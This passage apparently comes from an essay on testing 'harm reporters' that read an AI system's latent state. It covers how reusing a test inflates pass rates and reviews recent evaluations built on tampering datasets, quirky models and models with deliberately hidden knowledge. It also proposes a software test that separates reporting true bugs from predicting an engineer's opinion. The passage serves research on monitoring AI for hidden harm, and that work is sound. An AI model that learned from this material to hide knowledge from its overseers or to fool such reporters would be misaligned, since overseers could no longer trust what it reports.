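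Reusing the test to choose among reporters weakens it. A reporter with a true miss rate of 5% has a 4.6% chance of passing 60 cases without a miss. If the operators try 20 such reporters, the chance that at least one passes is about 61%. Once they choose a reporter by its test score, the withheld truth in those cases is no longer an independent check, so they need fresh cases for the final test.

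### How close have recent evaluations come?

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 include parts of this test. Mootz and colleagues used 600 paired maze scenes and found a failure that the overall miss rate had hidden, which is good evidence for testing in pairs. But the block that made the difference was visible on camera, so a viewer could have judged both scenes correctly. The pairs therefore tested what the latent state contained, not whether a reporter would agree with a mistaken overseer.

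*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) used the tampering datasets of Roger and colleagues, which come closer to a test of hidden harm. But their ranking score doesn't show whether a method's mistakes match those of a particular overseer.

The "quirky" language models of Mallen and colleagues allow both comparisons, with Bob as the overseer, but Bob's errors don't depend on what he could see. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues still listed as future work benchmarks for proposed solutions and models with deliberately hidden knowledge to stress-test those solutions. Nobody seems to have published the full test for a harm reporter that reads a robot's world model.

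Software may be the easiest place to start, as in the code example of Friedl and colleagues. Experimenters could collect pairs of programs where an engineer approves both and both pass the same visible tests, but only one passes a stronger set of withheld tests. Running those tests is inexpensive and damages no goods, so thousands of independent cases would be feasible. The results would show whether training on an engineer's labels produces a reporter of bugs or a predictor of the engineer's opinion. They would not show whether the same holds for latent states that a robot builds from camera images.
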